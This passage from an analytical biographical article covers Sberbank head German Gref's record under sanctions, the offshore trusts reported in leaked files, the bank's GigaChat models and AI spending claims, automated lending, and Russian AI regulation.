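That sum is trivial for the group as a whole. Net profit fell from about 1.2 trillion rubles in 2021 to about 270 billion in 2022, then recovered to 1.5 trillion in 2023 and nearly 1.6 trillion in 2024. Consumer prices rose by roughly 30 per cent between 2021 and 2024, so the 2024 profit, though a clear record in rubles, was about level with 2021 in real terms. Even so, the bank had only one very bad year under sanctions meant to cripple it. Sberbank earns most of its money from lending to Russians in rubles, which foreign governments cannot easily stop.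 The sanctions also left Russian savers with fewer places to take their money.

### Chips

Sanctions on Gref and his bank are legally separate from the export controls that affect Sberbank's work on AI. On 24 February 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send semiconductors, computers and much other technology to Russia, and said it would refuse most applications. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American software or machinery. These include practically every advanced processor, such as those that Taiwanese factories make for Nvidia. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022.

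The controls hurt AI more than ordinary banking. A payment system can run for years on old servers, but training a large AI model takes thousands of graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, working together for weeks or months. Developers also need newer processors to keep up with their rivals. Sberbank had built its 2019 supercomputer, Christofari, on Nvidia processors, and no Russian factory can make equivalent chips.

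Machines already in Russia can keep running despite export controls, and Russian buyers can obtain some chips through intermediaries in third countries. However, they pay more, have no assured supply and get no help from the manufacturer. Small shipments are also easier to hide than the quantities a new supercomputer needs. The controls therefore made large-scale AI slower and more expensive for Sberbank, but not impossible. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Gref said Russia had "all the resources, first and foremost intellectual resources" to maintain its technological development, according to TASS (2026). That is a reasonable claim about Russian engineers, but it does not address access to hardware.

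### Money offshore

Two groups of journalists have reported that Gref moved family wealth through offshore companies well before the 2022 sanctions. Both drew on files leaked from AsiaCiti, a Singapore firm that sets up and runs trusts. The files are part of the Pandora Papers, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained.

ICIJ reported in April 2022 that Gref had used AsiaCiti to restructure a $75 million family trust in 2015, after the annexation of Crimea had raised the risk of sanctions. More than $50 million later passed to a 24-year-old nephew who lived outside Russia, while Gref kept control. Soldatskikh and colleagues, at The Project, date the trust to 2011 and say its beneficiary changed in 2017, when the nephew was 22. They quote internal correspondence in which AsiaCiti wrote that Gref "remains the controlling figure". Gref told the firm in a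 letter that the money came from his salary and bonuses at Sberbank. This is at least arithmetically possible. The Project puts his income at no more than $15–16 million a year, so $75 million would be about five years' pay before tax and spending. Holding savings in a trust abroad is not in itself illegal.

The Project's larger claim is that Gref was the real owner of Altera Capital, a Luxembourg fund whose assets ranged from $300 million to almost $500 million. On paper, the owner was first a Swiss insurance company and later Kirill Androsov, Gref's former deputy at the economy ministry. The journalists infer Gref's ownership from two versions of a memorandum in the files. In a 2017 draft, Androsov asked for nearly all his offshore holdings, including Altera, to go on his death to a company the journalists identify as belonging to Gref's family. A 2018 version names Gref's nephew directly.

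The inference is plausible, since few people leave a fund of that size to a friend's young nephew. But a memorandum of wishes records who should inherit the assets, not who owns them now, and the reported documents do not show Gref taking money from Altera. A Sberbank subsidiary also rents offices in a Moscow building that belongs to Altera. The Project describes this as a state bank paying rent to a firm affiliated with its own president, which is true only if the inference about ownership is right.

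Ahmed Bilalov, the businessman suing Gref in New York, alleges that Gref asked him in 2011 to hand half of his controlling stake in a ski resort to Androsov for one dollar. Bilalov says he refused, and Sberbank later took over the business. An American court dismissed an earlier case in which the owner of a granite company accused Gref of racketeering over a similar takeover. According to The Project, AsiaCiti found signs of possible money laundering in the network and decided to stop serving it. Neither Gref nor the friends and colleagues named in the article answered The Project's questions.

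### Criticism of the economy, but not of the war

Shareholders re-elected Gref in 2023 for another four years. Since then he has become one of the more outspoken critics of Russian economic policy among the heads of state-owned companies, though within limits.

In December 2024, with the central bank's key rate at 21 per cent, Gref told investors that he saw "significant signals of economic slowdown", above all in housing construction and investment. He warned the central bank, led by Nabiullina, his partner in the briefing of January 2022, against "overshooting", according to Fortune's *The CEO of a state-run Russian banking giant admits the economy shows...* (2024). By February 2026 he could say that the slowdown had arrived. Growth had fallen from 4.9 per cent in 2024 to 1 per cent in 2025, about 45 per cent of industries were shrinking, and investment had declined for three consecutive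 quarters. He said investment might start to grow again at a key rate of around 12 per cent, according to Interfax's *Sberbank awaits faster move towards 12% key rate* (2026).

In June 2026 he went further and said that the old sources of growth were nearly exhausted. Unemployment was at a record low and factories were running close to capacity, so output could not rise much unless productivity did, and productivity was growing too slowly. He asked the state to protect small firms from administrative barriers, as the Gref programme had done 26 years earlier.

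A banker has an interest in lower rates, which bring in borrowers, but the diagnosis is respectable. In these remarks Gref blames high rates, the strong ruble, weak export prices and "external restrictions", but he does not mention the military budget. According to Fortune, record state spending on the war was driving inflation, and raising rates does less to restrain prices when the government is doing the spending.

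Gref's defenders can describe his conduct since 2022 as that of a technocrat limiting the damage. He warned Putin of the war's cost, kept savings safe and payments working for tens of millions of people who had no say in the war, and continued to speak frankly about the economy. Soldatskikh and colleagues see him as an important part of the system Putin built and say he professes support for the Kremlin's course while moving his own money abroad.

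The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times headline combines them, since the technocrats who saved the economy also saved Russia's means of fighting. A sound Sberbank protects pensioners, but it also lends to a war economy and pays dividends to the state. Gref may well have opposed the invasion in private, but his public actions would look much the same if he had supported it. Of the two readings, the second explains more of those actions, including where his criticism stops. The offshore files add little, because they suggest only that he did not trust Russia with all of his savings, which is also true of many Russians without power.

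### After 2027

Gref's current term ends in 2027, when he will be 63. On 22 October 2026, Sberbank confirmed the nomination of Dmitry Grigorenko, until recently a deputy prime minister and head of the government staff, to a senior post. The Moscow Times' *Ex-Deputy PM Grigorenko Nominated as Sberbank Deputy Board Chairman* (2026) places him on the board of directors, but according to Vedomosti, the supervisory board approved him in November as a deputy chairman of the management board, which Gref heads and which runs the bank day to day.

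According to the trade publication Sostav, Grigorenko will handle relations with the government and the regions, and the spread of digital technology and AI in the public sector. As a former deputy prime minister, he is an obvious subject of speculation about who will succeed Gref, though a deputy's post does not make him the heir, and Gref himself came to the top job from outside the management. On 23 October, the day after the nomination, the state broadcaster RT reported that Gref had called leaving state service the greatest moment of his life.

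## Promoting AI and speaking about its risks, 2022–2026

### GigaChat and the gap with China

Sberbank opened GigaChat, its rival to ChatGPT, to invited testers in April 2023. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier but did not offer it in Russia, which left room for a Russian product. GigaChat answers questions, drafts text, writes code and makes pictures using Kandinsky, Sberbank's image model. By September 2026 Gref was also promoting GigaCode, an assistant for programmers, and GigaAgent, according to Vesti, Russian state television's news site.

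In November 2025 Sberbank published a preview of GigaChat Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model uses only about 36 billion of them for any one fragment of text, because it contains many smaller networks and sends each fragment to just a few. This design reduces the computing power needed to run a very large model, which matters because Sberbank cannot buy all the chips it wants. Anyone with enough hardware can download and test the preview.

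Independent test results for Sberbank's AI models are much scarcer than the bank's own. MERA, a well-known set of tests for Russian-language models, comes from the AI Alliance, which Sberbank helped to found. The tasks may be fair, but Sberbank was involved in creating tests that are used to evaluate its own models.

In June 2026 Gref said that Russia was among the top five AI countries and six to eight months behind China. Seven years earlier he had called a place in the top five realistic, so by his account Russia has reached its goal. Its rank depends on the measure used. Russia is one of the few countries with a company that trains large language models from scratch, but it is far behind the leaders in funding and start-ups.

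The second claim is more precise and harder to defend. To measure a lag in months, someone has to give both countries' models the same tests and find the date when a Chinese model first reached GigaChat's present score. Without such a comparison, the figure is an estimate by the head of a company with a stake in the answer. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Gref told the AI Journey conference on 26 November that progress in AI had sped up two to three times in 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). If he is right, an eight-month lag now represents as much progress as a lag of 16 to 24 months did before.

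### What Sberbank spends and what it counts

The figures for Sberbank's spending on AI and for the gains from it come from Gref and the bank.

| Period | Spending on AI | Gain, by Sberbank's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1 billion a year | about $3 billion a year |
| 2024 | just over 100 billion rubles | part of the three-year total |
| 2025 | 150 billion rubles | part of the three-year total |
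| 2026 | 350 billion rubles (plan) | 550 billion rubles (forecast) |
| Three years to 2026 | 600 billion rubles (plan) | about 1.5 trillion rubles |
| 2027–2029 | not disclosed | lower in relation to spending |

In November 2025, Gref said Sberbank would increase its investment in AI to 350 billion rubles in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). At the bank's investor day on 12 November 2026, he said it had earned 1.5 trillion rubles from AI in three years, according to the business news agency Prime's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026).

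These two reports are inconsistent. Interfax reported that Gref expected 1.4 trillion rubles of income from AI in 2024 and 2025 alone. With the 550 billion forecast for 2026, the total should be close to 2 trillion, not 1.5 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the 1.4 trillion figure also covered 2026. Subtracting 550 billion from 1.5 trillion leaves 950 billion for 2024 and 2025, or about 475 billion a year, which makes a rise to 550 billion in 2026 plausible.

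Sberbank calls the gain an "effect". In business use, the word usually covers extra income, lower costs and avoided losses, measured against what the company would have earned without the technology. The choice of comparison can change the answer several times over. Suppose a bank lends 1 trillion rubles and a new model cuts the share it loses from 4 per cent to 3. The effect is 10 billion rubles. But if the bank compares the model with the rules of thumb it used twenty years ago, when it lost 8 per cent, the effect is 50 billion, with the same model and the same loans. (These figures are only for illustration.)

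Nobody outside the bank appears to have checked the total. Sberbank's auditors examine interest, fees, wages and bad debts, none of which has a separate line for AI. An effect of 500 billion rubles a year would equal nearly a third of the group's net profit for 2024. That is possible for a bank that automates most of its lending, but nobody can confirm it from the published accounts.

The payoff of 1.5 trillion is two and a half times the planned spending of 600 billion, close to the threefold return of 2023, but the ratio is misleading because the two figures cover different kinds of AI. Gref said in 2025 that practically all the planned money would go to generative AI, which was not yet paying for itself, while the payoff would come from AI as a whole. The gains therefore come largely from older kinds of model, such as those that score borrowers.

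According to Prime, Gref said at the investor day that generative AI did not pay off for Sberbank or any other company that creates it, and that an early start with AI had saved the bank. His claim about other companies is too sweeping, since many of them do not publish full accounts. He also warned investors that the return would worsen in 2027–2029 because spending would grow faster than income, Lenta.ru reported. He cited the head of Google as saying that investing too little would cost far more than investing, and added, "We have the same feeling."

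Some of this is reasonable, since customers may come to expect a bank they can talk to, and a Russian bank that rented a foreign model could lose access overnight. Sberbank can also afford to invest in AI as a precaution. Its dividends for the three years to 2026 came to more than 2.4 trillion rubles, four times its planned spending on AI. But fear of missing out can be used to justify any sum, and shareholders will now find it harder to judge the spending. The business daily Kommersant reported that the new strategy for 2027–2029 gives no figure for AI investment, whereas the previous one had planned 600 billion rubles. Gref did say that Sberbank would invest in data centres and might buy companies in that market. Kommersant reports that the bank met the old strategy's targets for profitability, capital and dividends but gives no final figure for AI, so it is unclear whether Sberbank kept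 to the 350 billion rubles planned for 2026.

Gref told investors that the bank would create new sources of income "explosively". The group's non-core businesses, its previous attempt at new income, took in 419 billion rubles in the first nine months of 2026 but cost nearly 536 billion to run, a slightly larger shortfall than a year before. Gref now plans to give up the businesses that will not make money in the medium term, but will keep subsidising those he considers strategic. He also plans to sell all the bank's surplus warehouses to online marketplaces by the end of the year.

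### Loans and jobs

Gref said in February 2026 that software makes 99.9 per cent of Sberbank's lending decisions on individuals. In November, according to Prime, he put the share at 99 per cent for the retail business and about 80 per cent for corporate clients, against a target of 75 per cent. The two retail figures may cover different kinds of decision, but there is a tenfold difference in how many they leave to people, from 10,000 in a million applications at 99 per cent to 1,000 at 99.9 per cent.

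These percentages appear to be shares of the number of decisions, not of the amount lent. A bank can let a model decide on thousands of small overdrafts while a committee decides on the largest loans, so 80 per cent of corporate decisions may account for much less than 80 per cent of corporate lending.

Gref argues for automation on the grounds that AI decides faster and more accurately, with smaller losses, and is "independent". He has a point, because a model doesn't favour relatives or get tired. But it learns from the bank's own records. If loan officers used to turn away a certain kind of applicant, the bank doesn't know whether those people would have repaid, and a model trained on its files may repeat the officers' decisions. Gref made a related point on 23 October, when he told a conference at SberUniversity, the bank's training school, that AI learns only from the data people have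 given it.

Sberbank cut staff in 2025, and reports attributed the cuts to AI. High interest rates and a slowing economy also gave banks reason to cut jobs that year, so the headcount alone does not show how many jobs software took over. Gref does not deny that it takes some. At a Moscow start-up summit on 29 September 2026, he said he spent much of his time thinking up new businesses to employ people "freed" from banking, according to RIA Novosti. The non-core businesses he is now closing were also meant to take the bank beyond banking. He said he was not very worried about his own job, because he could not see AI replacing the head of a company within ten years.

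In November he was more optimistic about everyone else, telling investors that the role of skilled people would grow because nobody could yet trust AI to rethink the basis of a business. He expected AI gradually to take over writing code and developing new products, while people kept innovation, new business models and the study of customers' needs, Prime reported. It is hard to separate developing products from innovation, however. Sberbank also employs thousands of programmers, who are skilled people too, and the role of skilled people could grow even if there were fewer of them.

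### Anxiety, agents and weapons

At the SberUniversity conference, Gref called the pace of AI's development probably one of the greatest challenges of the day. He said that about two years earlier he had been in a state of anxiety. He could see where things were heading, but not which human functions AI would master or what would be left for people, since the tool was starting to become an actor in its own right. He said that worry had passed and been replaced by new ones, which Prime's report does not list.

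On the same day he called AI "a baby", however frightening or advanced it seemed. He said that almost all of today's AI is based on large language models, which learn from human language. He said AI is faster than people and misses no pattern, but covers only reason, not emotions (RIA Novosti). He therefore advised people with questions about their inner state to turn to a human being.

None of this explains why Gref worries less about AI than he did in 2024. By his own estimate, progress has since accelerated and is two to three times faster than expected, and AI has moved from the virtual world into the physical one. Those changes should worry him more. Perhaps he has got used to the technology, or two more years of daily work with it have shown him its limits. The second explanation fits better with what he says about AI agents.

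An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps, such as collecting a client's documents, checking them and drafting a contract. On 23 September 2026, Gref told GigaConf, Sberbank's technology conference, that such systems had been at most 55 per cent accurate a year earlier. He said they now performed tasks reliably, but that whether to trust them with complex ones was "a big question" (Prime).

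Simple arithmetic shows why complexity matters so much. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

*q*ⁿ.

If an AI agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes a 12-step task about 54 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it completes the same task 89 per cent of the time, but a 50-step task only 61 per cent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some errors, and errors tend to come in clusters. But they show how Gref can praise the systems for routine tasks and still hesitate over long ones. He made a similar distinction in finance, where he said large models were already more accurate than the best experts but not yet as dependable as the conventional software the bank had built up over decades.

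There is little evidence of Gref's views on military AI. A remark attributed to him in June 2026 likens the military race in AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but the attribution is too weak to support firm conclusions. The comparison could be used to argue either for treaties to limit military AI or for a rush to build it first. Gref's firmly reported statements all favour building AI, though for national self-reliance and not for the army.

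### Do the statements agree?

Many of Gref's statements about AI's benefits and risks are consistent once lending models are distinguished from agents. A lending model makes the same narrow prediction millions of times, and the bank learns within months or years whether it was right. An agent handles a new situation each time and has no comparable record. Gref can therefore leave 99 per cent of retail decisions to lending models while doubting agents.

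Gref's forecast for 2029 is harder to interpret. Prime reported that he told investors he saw Sberbank as "fully autonomous" by the end of that year, though this would still be a managed autonomy. Lenta.ru, covering the same speech, wrote that the bank did not expect to become more autonomous by 2029. Prime's account is more reliable because it quotes him directly, while Lenta.ru paraphrases. If Prime is right, Gref expects that within about three years the bank will run itself, using agents he did not fully trust in September, and that its people will become more important. He did not define "managed", so it is unclear how these expectations fit together.

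He also said that Sberbank did not see AI as magic or a deity and would calmly give up algorithms if it had to. But he told the same audience that the bank could not carry out its strategy without investing in AI and that leaving the market was impossible, so the first remark is best read as reassurance.

Gref made his boldest claim on 4 December 2026, at a conference called "Made in Sber". According to Vesti, he repeated his June diagnosis that higher productivity was the only way out, and called AI the main tool for achieving it. Kommersant overstated his claim, reporting that AI itself was the only way out.

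Even the milder version goes further than his own figures support. In September he had estimated AI's effect on Russia's GDP at up to 1 per cent, with larger gains after 2030, according to a Vesti headline. One per cent of GDP equals a single year of growth at 2025's weak rate. If the larger gains come after 2030, AI cannot do much about the slowdown of 2026. Gref also expects Sberbank's own returns from AI to worsen until 2029, even though the bank has more data and more programmers than almost any other Russian company.

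He would presumably answer that delay is worse. At GigaConf he said that waiting for cheaper and more reliable technology suited mainly companies without competitors, and that others should start investing and experimenting or be overtaken. This advice is consistent with his view that generative AI does not pay its makers, because a customer can profit from a product that its maker sells at a loss. But Sberbank is itself a maker of AI and plans to turn it into a new source of income, so companies that follow Gref's advice are its potential customers. At AI Journey he also accepted that there was a bubble in the AI market but denied that it threatened the world economy, RT reported.

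### Regulation

There is little record of Gref's views on regulating AI. He talks readily about what AI can and cannot do, but his reported remarks of autumn 2026 contain no proposal on when the state should step in, what it should forbid or who should be liable for AI's mistakes. He came closest to a position at GigaConf, where he said that each company should weigh its own risks and decide for itself how far to trust AI. That leaves out the people affected by these decisions, such as an applicant whom a model has refused a loan.

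The Bank of Russia, which supervises Sberbank, prefers soft rules for AI in finance. In 2025 it issued a voluntary code of ethics, much as the AI Alliance had done for industry in general in 2021.

Parliament has gone further, though mainly to help developers. The main provisions of Law 243-FZ, on supporting AI development, took effect on 1 September 2026. The law provides for state support and sets rules for large foundation models, general-purpose systems that developers build other products on. It also defines an approach to "sovereign" and "national" AI, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper. In October the digital ministry was preparing six decrees to fill in the details.

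These details matter to Sberbank because a narrower definition of sovereign AI would leave fewer companies to share the support. Gref told investors in November that Sberbank was the only company left on the Russian market developing the whole technological stack for sovereign models, from language and health care to images, video and the control of robots, Lenta.ru reported. A definition close to that description would suit Sberbank well. But Yandex also develops language models, so Gref's claim depends on what counts as the whole stack, and no Russian stack extends to advanced chips.

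In October experts published a second text, a draft law on the safe use of AI systems. The draft, which had not yet become law, would create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions. The last rule could be expensive for the bank, which automates 99 per cent of its retail decisions. The expense would depend largely on whether "review" means checking every refusal or only those that customers contest.

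Others in the industry have been more explicit than Gref about regulation. Valentin Malykh, who heads language-model development at the AI subsidiary of the telephone company MTS, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that new leading models now appear every week, while a bill took about half a year to pass through the last parliament. Denis Astafyev, a financial-technology entrepreneur, would regulate how AI is used rather than the technology itself. He thinks AI in medicine needs monitoring, a record of failures and a person able to stop an error, but a greeting-card generator does not. Sergei Karpovich of the technology group T1 wants a law that sets out principles and leaves technical requirements to rules that officials can update more easily.

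Rossiyskaya Gazeta objects that strict rules meant for safety might strengthen the biggest firms, because large companies can pay for expert assessments, tests and lawyers, and small developers often cannot. Sberbank could therefore do well under strict rules, which would burden its smaller competitors more, as well as under light ones, which would not interfere with its loan models.

Gref's silence matters most on liability. Artem Sheikin, a senator who works on constitutional legislation, said in October that creators, manufacturers and users would share responsibility for AI's errors, in banking among other fields, according to Regions.ru. When Sberbank refuses a loan using a model it built itself, it fills all three roles and would bear all the responsibility. When it sells GigaChat or an agent to another company, who pays for a mistake would depend on how responsibility is divided. If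 lawmakers turned Gref's advice that each company should judge its own risks into a rule, the buyer would bear most of the cost.
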